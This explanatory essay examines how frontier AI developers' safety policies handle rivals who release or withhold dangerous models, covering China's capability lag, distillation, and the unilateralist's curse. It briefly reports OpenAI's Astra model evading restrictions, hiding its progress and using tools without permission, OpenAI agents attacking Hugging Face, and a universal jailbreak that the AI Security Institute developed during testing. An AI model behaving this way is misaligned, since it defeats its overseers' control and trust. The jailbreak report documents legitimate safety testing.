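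American developers also worry about Chinese competitors. Those companies learn a great deal from American models, so delaying a release in the United States may slow them as well, and they may catch up by less than the length of the delay.

Epoch AI compares countries on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. It measures how long Chinese models take to match a score that an American model reached first. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a similar figure of six and a half months.

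Epoch measures the lead by public release dates. The ChinaTalk article on slowing down suggests that the true lead is about two months longer, because American companies keep their best models internal for longer than Chinese companies do. The two-month figure is the writer's personal estimate.

To estimate how far behind Chinese developers would be on their own, ChinaTalk relies mainly on work by the think tank IFP:

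1. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Given how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. IFP estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one.

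That leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch measured. ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. Its writer suspects that following saves them slightly more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only part of what he calls "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Chinese companies can also learn from published research or stolen secrets, and buy training material cheaply a few months after American companies paid full price.

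The third step is the weak point, because IFP calibrated it against little evidence, including experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that distillation raised a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, using 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. But DeepSeek was training the small model on output from its own large one, which is easier than extracting a frontier model's abilities through a competitor's paid service. Researchers estimate the Chinese lag at about three to six months, according to the same article, and Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that it could almost double without distillation, a ratio close to IFP's.

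### What would a delayed release do to them?

ChinaTalk expects longer holds before release to preserve the true American lead and perhaps to widen it. Its figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose a Chinese developer needs seven months to match an American model after its release, or 13 to 14 months after its completion if it has to work alone:

| American developer holds its finished model for | Chinese developer matches it, counted from completion | Counted from public release |
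|---|---|---|
| No time | 7 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 13 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 13 to 14 months | 1 to 2 months |

On these assumptions, a six-month hold slows the follower by six months. A twelve-month hold adds almost no further delay, because by then the Chinese developer would have built an equivalent model on its own. The longer hold would also make China appear to have nearly caught up, since the public would see the Chinese model a month or two after the American one. The calculation is crude, because a developer can learn from several models at once and from older ones, but it suggests that holding a model back for more than about half a year brings no further benefit.

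The benefit of delaying a release also shrinks if American companies stop distillation in other ways. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these measures last, Chinese developers will fall further behind even when American companies release promptly, so a delay will deprive them of much less.

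ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will hold completely. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. A model's actions are also harder to hide than its reasoning, because the customer sees every step when Claude edits files and runs tests on their computer. Chinese companies can train on those steps, and they seem to have drawn on American models most for coding.

Early reports from China are consistent with the idea that Chinese developers depend on such access. Z.ai (Zhipu) missed its November date for its flagship model, GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, quoted an unnamed source who said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reported an estimate that China's lag could grow to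 nine months.

On November 19, however, a new American rule restricted the overseas data centres from which Chinese companies rent advanced chips. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution distinguished between the effects of losing American models' outputs and losing computing power. Chinese developers use the outputs mostly in later training, so losing them should first slow the smaller releases between flagships. Losing computing power should mainly affect the long pretraining runs behind the flagships. If he is right, delayed American releases would slow China's frequent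 updates sooner than its next flagships.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that policymakers should stop asking about the present gap and ask what it would become if the United States slowed down. The answer depends on how much of China's ability is home-grown and how much comes from American chips, models and training material. On ChinaTalk's figures, a moderate slowdown would be much less risky than the simple picture of a race suggests.

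Such figures may not reassure everyone. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the US would need before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is largely psychological, and that people who fear losing to China will always find some sign that it is catching up.

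In the racing model, the safety level a leading developer can choose depends on its lead and its enmity, meaning how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be. With a lead of 0.2, a developer that thinks a Chinese victory would be half as bad as a disaster can choose a safety level of 0.4, while one that thinks it would be just as bad can choose only 0.2. Two people can therefore agree on how far behind China is and still disagree about how long an American company can wait.

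ChinaTalk's calculation also assumes that all American developers hold back their models at the same time. If Anthropic withholds a model while OpenAI sells one of similar ability, Chinese companies can learn from OpenAI's model, and Anthropic's delay does very little to slow them.

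## What have developers promised to do when rivals do or do not hold back?

Most clauses about rivals concern a careless competitor, and allow a developer to relax its own rules once someone else has created the danger. Anthropic has also promised to delay its models in some situations, depending on what its competitors do.

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Both levels require safeguards against severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

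The rival clause comes under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area, on these conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
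- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

If a competitor sold a model with strong hacking skills and hardly any filters, OpenAI could loosen the misuse classifiers on its own model's cyber functions, but it would have to announce the change and leave its biological safeguards alone. Such a competitor is plausible, since Anthropic said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, as Constantin reported.

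If a competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is therefore the one that limits OpenAI, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself. It would also struggle to confirm what safeguards a competitor has, because developers keep many details of their filters and security secret.

The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned only a competitor that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework also covers a competitor that develops one, so it could apply to a model that never goes on sale.

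OpenAI also considers competitors in its ordinary safety reviews. Before a deployment, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses whether the safeguards are good enough and advises senior management. The group weighs four things, including the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it judges from other companies' models and public evidence about their safeguards. The three conditions do not apply to this review, so OpenAI could take a competitor's carelessness into account without invoking the rival clause. It does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

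The framework's guideline for Critical models is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the framework after concluding that Astra might already have critical cyber capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in late September that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

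Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls. Whether the pause kept OpenAI's promise to halt depends on whether a model that "may" be Critical counts as Critical and on when OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, both of which OpenAI decides.

### How Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

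Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the company's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

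Anthropic's pledge always had some conditions. The company could revise the policy at any time, and in earlier versions it warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. In the second version, it also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. It argued that it would then add little to the risk.

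On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0. The new version lists the company's own plans separately from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

Anthropic describes its reason as a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what every developer does, so if one pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also be unable to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

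GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause. This gave the company an incentive not to say so, which could mislead everyone about the risk.

Some evidence suggests that this was a real problem. On February 10, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. A company that has to slow down if its model crosses the threshold is badly placed to make that judgement.

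Mowshowitz argued against the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on his blog, thezvi. He approved of Anthropic announcing in advance that it would not keep its earlier promises. But people had relied on those promises, and he argued that breaking them made it harder for others to trust Anthropic later, including developers and governments that might want to coordinate with it. Some outsiders concluded that safety commitments from any AI company were worthless. Other critics objected that if Anthropic had always meant its pledge to depend on its competitors, it could have said so in the pledge.

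Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the new version, thinks the old strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. He was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

Anthropic could have made much of this argument in 2023, when it also had competitors who would have been free to continue during a pause. The argument may well show that promising to pause even if rivals didn't was unwise, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic made that promise and let people rely on it for more than two years. Part of the answer is that Anthropic had hoped its policy would help create a consensus about risk and prompt governments to act, but its own review, as Mowshowitz summarises it, found that no consensus had formed and governments had moved very slowly.

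### When Anthropic still promises to wait

PC Gamer reported that the commitment to pause was gone. This is too strong, because an appendix on competitors still requires delays in some cases. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the appendix covers these situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
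| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Under the appendix, Anthropic has no duty to delay when it is in a close race and at least one competitor is careless, even if all the others have excellent safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. In April it also clarified that it can pause whenever it sees fit, but it could do that without any policy.

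Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI capabilities are improving at twice the expected rate and twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. In the second case, automation must plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

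Anthropic defines double the rate as two years of ordinary progress in one year. In its example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold improvement overall. To double that rate, the developer would have to achieve an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a single year.

Under this definition, neither promise applies to a model that is extremely good at hacking unless it also transforms AI research. Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking ability, so nothing in the appendix would require the company to hold back a similar model.

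But the threshold may be close. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is close to the policy's definition of the threshold, although METR looked at well-specified tasks and the policy covers capabilities overall. In July Anthropic also clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI were merely keeping progress steady while other sources of progress slowed down. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether the threshold has been met, and deciding that it has could still oblige the company to wait or get an outside review. The bad incentive that GovAI described therefore remains, though it is weaker than before.

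The policy also contains rules for going ahead in a dangerous situation. If Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own are creating a high risk across the industry, and it justifies continuing partly by its small marginal risk, it must explain this in a public Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The explanation has to include:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
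- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- any benefits of continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation

If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, must both approve the report. Normally, only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. This is a stronger internal check than anything in OpenAI's rival clause, but unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to stay more protective than the competitor it cites.

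### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has the loosest rival clause. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company said that some precautions do much less good if only one developer takes them. For example, securing Google's model weights does little to protect the public if thieves steal equally good ones from another developer. Google therefore presented its protocols as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many had to do so, or promise to announce a decision not to follow a protocol for this reason.

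Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, includes a test that works like a rival clause, though Meta doesn't present it as one. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of its listed catastrophic scenarios. If so, and Meta can't reduce the risk, it stops development. A model that attackers could easily replace with a competitor's product would not uniquely enable the scenario, so other companies' releases can move Meta's model below the highest risk level.

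The main limits in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 are fixed numbers that do not depend on what competitors do. One is that the model should answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted queries about dangerous subjects.

| Policy | What triggers the clause | What the developer may or must do | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards in that area, but must keep them above the competitor's | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger |
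| Anthropic, July 2026: going ahead | Risk is high across the industry, and Anthropic relies on its small marginal risk | May continue, with the approval of its board and trust if the argument plays a major role | A comparison with competitors, its effect on the decision, any benefits, and its advocacy |
| Anthropic, July 2026: waiting | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close competitors have strong safeguards | Must delay highly capable models as needed | Nothing specific to this decision |
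| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | May not adopt some of its own | Nothing specific to this decision |
| Meta, February 2025 | Attackers can already do the same damage with other tools | May place its model at a lower risk level | Nothing specific to this decision |
| xAI, August 2025 | Its main numerical limits do not refer to competitors | No change | Does not apply |

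### What if the competitor withholds its model?

None of these clauses is written for Developer B, which releases a dangerous model and says it did so because Developer A was holding back a comparable one. Most of them make B's position harder to defend.

Under OpenAI's clause, B would have to show that A had developed its model without comparable safeguards. B would normally fail, because keeping a model away from the public is a very strong safeguard against misuse by the public. B might succeed if A's security were so poor that thieves could easily steal the model. B's justification would then be A's poor security, and B's own safeguards would still have to be better than A's.

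Meta's test would become stricter, because attackers can't use a model that A keeps to itself, so B's model might be the first to give them the dangerous ability. A's restraint would also be a sign that other developers are taking precautions, which would remove Google's main excuse for not taking them. xAI's limit on dangerous answers would not change.

Anthropic's appendix is harder to apply, because it refers to models that competitors have developed, whether or not they have released them. Suppose OpenAI finishes a highly capable model and withholds it, and Anthropic has a similar one. Anthropic is no longer clearly in the lead, so its promise to use a lead for safety does not apply. That leaves only its promise to match competitors that can all argue strongly that they have contained catastrophic risk.

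If OpenAI is withholding the model because it can't make that argument, this promise doesn't apply either. Anthropic would then have no specific duty to wait, because OpenAI had admitted that its model wasn't safe enough. Anthropic probably did not intend this result.

On a stricter reading of the same text, Anthropic might have to withhold its model too. OpenAI could say that it has contained the risk by keeping its model under guard. Anthropic would then have to match OpenAI's "overall risk reduction posture", which might include withholding. The policy doesn't settle which reading is right, and Anthropic would have to decide while it had a great deal of money at stake.

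In these clauses, no developer promises to withhold a model for as long as a competitor does, or to refrain from taking that competitor's customers in the meantime.

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI made a much more generous promise in its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of developing AGI could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It planned to work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

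Under its Charter, OpenAI would stop competing with a rival that was both ahead and careful. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, OpenAI would then resemble a team with an enmity of almost zero. Such a team has almost no reason to undercut the leader when it is behind, so the leader can take full precautions.

The promise was still on OpenAI's website in 2025, seven years after the company made it, but it has had no visible effect on how OpenAI competes. OpenAI's price war with Anthropic in September 2026 doesn't prove that it broke the promise, because OpenAI itself decides whether another project shares its values, is careful enough, and is likely enough to succeed. If it judged that no rival met these conditions, it could keep competing indefinitely without violating the Charter.

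OpenAI was also a small non-profit laboratory when it made the promise. It now has investors and many customers, who would suffer badly if it stopped competing. Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 2026 is easier for it to accept, because a common limit would hold OpenAI and its competitors at the same point without requiring any of them to drop out.

### The joint commitments of 2023, 2024 and 2026

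Developers have also made promises together, usually at a government's request. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments at the White House. The commitments included having their own staff and outsiders test models before release, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The promises did not depend on what the other companies did, and no company promised to delay a model that did badly in the tests.

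Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. The signatories included xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose competitors are careless. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rival clause, or with Anthropic's statement that it can't follow its recommendations for the industry if other companies don't. But each company sets its own risk thresholds, so it can avoid openly contradicting the text by deciding that a risk is tolerable when other companies are already creating it.

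President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, NDTV Profit reported. An auditor could at least check whether a company follows its own policy, but if that policy allows weaker safeguards in response to a rival's actions, the company could weaken them and still pass the audit.

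Amodei wanted more than this by November, including mandatory testing by government agencies or other outsiders, according to Scripps News.

### How well have companies kept their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) graded the 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments. They used a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

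Because Wang and colleagues used only public evidence, a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. This matters especially for the security of model weights, since a company has good reasons not to tell thieves how it protects them. The scores measure openness at least as much as safety. Still, competitors have little reason to rely on a promise that outsiders can't check.

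Following the Seoul commitments, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. One of the most common gaps was that the frameworks did not specify when the company would pause development.

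This study graded what companies had written, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. A strict standard borrowed from older industries will also produce low scores in a field this new. Neither study tested whether companies keep their promises when a competitor gains an advantage, the situation that matters most for rival clauses.

Compliance with the Seoul commitments has been mixed in individual cases. xAI met the February 2025 deadline with only a draft framework and did not publish a final one until August. Also in August, 60 British politicians accused Google of violating the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without enough information about its safety tests.

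After the first year of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, which might have made its models look less capable than they were. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded by improving how it tracked compliance and by relaxing the rules, for example by requiring evaluations every six months instead of every three. Three months may have been too short, since Anthropic said it had led to rushed work, but the episode shows how easily a company can loosen a commitment it has failed to meet.

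### Can a promise without a law still bind?

A voluntary commitment can influence a company through its reputation, its employees, its competitors and later legislation.

Version 3.0 did some damage to Anthropic's reputation. Mowshowitz writes that almost all mainstream coverage described the company as abandoning or walking back its main safety promises. Nine months after the change, Anthropic's stock market debut valued it at up to $2 trillion, though the value soon settled at around $1.3 trillion. The broken pledge did not deter investors, and some may even have welcomed it, since a company that never has to pause is a safer source of profit.

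Employees can do more than outsiders because they know what the company is doing. Under its policy, Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report violations anonymously, and does not use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. Until July, though, it had promised the unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary security clearance. Employees can also expose a broken rule more easily than a missed goal. Many of Anthropic's current safety plans are goals that it grades publicly, not hard commitments, so fewer failures would count as violations.

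The evidence that companies copy each other's policies is quite good. In footnotes to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for which dangers to track. Mowshowitz, despite his criticism, agrees that Anthropic's policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop frameworks. But the practice of writing a framework spread most clearly, and companies can copy that without delaying any model.

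These frameworks then helped shape the law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for violations. New York's RAISE Act also uses the idea. Legislators could hardly have required such documents so soon if several companies hadn't already shown they could write them. This is probably the best argument for voluntary commitments, because a promise can matter even if the company later weakens it, as long as a legislature has adopted part of it by then.

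Companies have limited how much of their promises becomes enforceable by writing separate documents for their legal duties. Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework", and thezvi reproduces Calvin's complaint that it is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under Californian and European rules, while the company still uses its Preparedness Framework to define its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

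Having separate voluntary and compliance documents is sensible, because a careful company would promise less if every ambitious promise became legally binding. But the rival clauses and Anthropic's promises to delay are in the voluntary documents. A regulator who enforced only the compliance documents could do little if Anthropic decided that it no longer had a significant lead, or if OpenAI, after a competitor's release, lowered its safeguards without announcing the change.

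## Does releasing a model because a rival holds one back count as pacing?

Releasing a model because a rival holds one back usually does not count as pacing. If Developer A withholds a model because of a dangerous capability, and Developer B then sells the same capability to the public, B removes the protection that A gave up sales to provide. B may still have good reasons to release its model, and in some cases the release does not undo the effect of A's delay. Much depends on why A is waiting and on what customers can do with B's model.

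### What happens to the defenders' head start?

The figures in this example are invented. In week 0, A finishes a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. A gives defenders access immediately but plans to keep the model from the public for 16 weeks, so defenders can repair their systems first. B has a comparable model and starts selling it to the public in week 4.

Attackers who couldn't use A's model can now rent B's, so the defenders have had 4 weeks to prepare instead of 16. However many developers there are, the head start is the shortest delay among them:

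head start = min(A's delay, B's delay, C's delay, …)

Each delay runs from the week in which defenders first got access.

| A releases in | B releases in | Defenders' head start | Weeks lost through B's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 16 | Week 4 | 4 weeks | 12 |
| Week 16 | Week 16 or later | 16 weeks | 0 |
| Week 0 | Week 4 | None | 0 |

Defenders lose 12 weeks if B releases in week 4 while A is waiting, but they lose no time if A released in week 0, because attackers already have A's model.

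Twelve weeks can matter a great deal, because software maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw. A 16-week head start covers that whole period, while a 4-week one covers less than a third of it. B's release also gives A a reason to stop waiting, since A would be losing sales to keep attackers from something they can buy from B.

B might reply that a third developer, C, was going to release a similar model in week 6 anyway, so waiting would have protected the defenders for only two more weeks. That is a fair point, but C can make a stronger one, because B had already released in week 4 and C's release took no more time from the defenders. By this reasoning, B's release took two weeks from the defenders and C's took none, although the two releases together took 12.

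Something similar may have happened to the head start that Anthropic gave defenders with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. Four weeks after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the head start was disappearing faster than expected, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking.

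The comparison came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran both models through a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. On the hardest of AISI's separate hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The simulated network had no active defenders, so these results provide little evidence about attacks on well-guarded companies.

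GPT-5.5 was on general sale, but OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and gave more permissive versions only to vetted defenders. How much of the head start was lost therefore depends on how well the safeguards worked. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from confirming that the final version worked.

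This makes it harder to judge what Anthropic's wait achieved. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports that Amodei said the four-month wait gave many companies time to prepare. But GPT-5.5 was on sale for at least the last five weeks of it. For those weeks, his claim holds only if OpenAI's safeguards stopped most attackers.

Withholding Mythos protected people less once a comparable model was on sale, but Anthropic had decided to withhold it in early April, when it expected to be the only company with such a model for at least six months. AISI's results therefore don't support The Decoder's suggestion that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution. There is also no evidence that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 because Anthropic was holding Mythos back.

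### Marginal risk rises when a rival holds back

Developers often defend a release by saying that similar models are already available, as the Grover team did in 2019, and several safety policies now allow for this argument. But developer B can't use it while developer A is withholding its model. A's restraint, which B cites to justify its release, raises the marginal risk of that release because people can't already get a similar model from A.

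B also earns the most money from a release in this situation, since customers who want the capability can't buy it from A. Because B's profit and the public's risk rise together, there is good reason for someone other than B to check whether the release is safe.

However, attackers might use tools other than A's model. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that was just as good at finding flaws but needed more scaffolding, meaning more guidance from the user. If the analysis is right, skilled attackers already had a substitute, so A's delay and B's release both matter less than in the example. A model that works without such guidance could still make a large difference to attackers who lack the skill to provide it.

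Comparing each release only with the previous one also misses the cumulative increase in capability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an internal estimate from February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

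Suppose developers take turns releasing a new model each month, and the length of tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every 4.7 months. Each new model can handle tasks about 16% longer than the last, so its developer can say that it has added very little. After a year, the tasks are nearly six times as long. A developer that relies on marginal risk should therefore also compare its model with those available about a year earlier.

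### Why is A holding back?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of a defect in that particular model. When testers blocked the normal way of completing a task, the model tended to evade the restrictions, hide its progress and try to use tools without permission, according to 虎嗅网's *国庆黄金周AI巨头动态* (2026).

A competitor whose model doesn't have the defect that led OpenAI to delay its own can release it without undoing that delay, because the public still can't use the defective model. If one carmaker postpones a new car because the brakes fail, other carmakers can keep selling theirs. OpenAI itself soon launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to its first partners within days of OpenAI's decision, and that didn't undo the delay either if Argon didn't have the same defect.

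B does have to check its own model, though. Frontier developers train their models in similar ways, so similar faults are likely to appear in several of them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it. If A announces a defect, B can test its own model for it, and if the model fails, B has its own reason to wait.

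Anthropic held back Mythos mainly because criminals could use it to break into computers. A comparable model from another developer would give criminals the same help even if it followed every instruction perfectly, and that reliability could make it more useful to them. In a case like this, the second developer's release undoes the first's delay to the extent that the second's safeguards fail.

Some delays have more than one cause. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra partly because of what attackers might do with it and partly to improve control over its own agents. If a rival had released a comparable hacking model in August, defenders would have lost some of the benefit of the delay, but OpenAI's new monitoring would have been just as useful.

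A may also be holding back because it has no choice. In June, while export controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models, OpenAI went ahead with a model that Axios compared to Mythos. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that it was unclear why the government treated the two companies differently, and that personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration had reportedly contributed to the order. A release by OpenAI could create the same danger if officials were worried about the capability, but if they were mostly settling a quarrel, OpenAI could learn nothing about safety from Anthropic's absence from the market.

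The Decoder noted that some critics suspected Anthropic limited Mythos because it was short of computing power. A delay for purely commercial reasons isn't restraint, so B can't be accused of taking advantage of A's caution. But defenders may still benefit from the delay, and if B releases a dangerous model, they lose the same number of weeks whatever A's motive.

| Why A keeps its model from the public | Does B's release undo the delay? |
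|---|---|
| A's model has a defect | No, if B's model doesn't share it |
| The capability is dangerous | Yes, as far as the public can use it through B's model |
| The government ordered it | Only if the order was about a capability that B's model also has |
| A is late or short of computers | A has no safety delay to undo, but defenders may lose time |

B won't always know which of these reasons applies. A can have several and prefer to talk about the most flattering one. B can still run its own model through the tests whose results worried A, and it should be slow to assume that A's reasons are commercial when that assumption is convenient.

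### The unilateralist's curse

Even if B has no wish to exploit A's absence and believes that its release will do more good than harm, it may be wrong. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make this mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the harms, so it goes ahead and changes the temperature for everyone.

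If each of N developers has an independent chance p of judging a harmful release to be safe, the chance that at least one of them gets it wrong is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of five developers has a 20% chance of error, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves a 67% chance that at least one releases the model. With ten developers, that chance rises to 89%. If better testing reduced each developer's chance of error to 5%, the chance of a harmful release with five developers would still be 23%.

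The problem is that the most optimistic of these developers decides for everyone. It arises even though none of them is greedy or biased towards releasing. Bostrom and his co-authors compare this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

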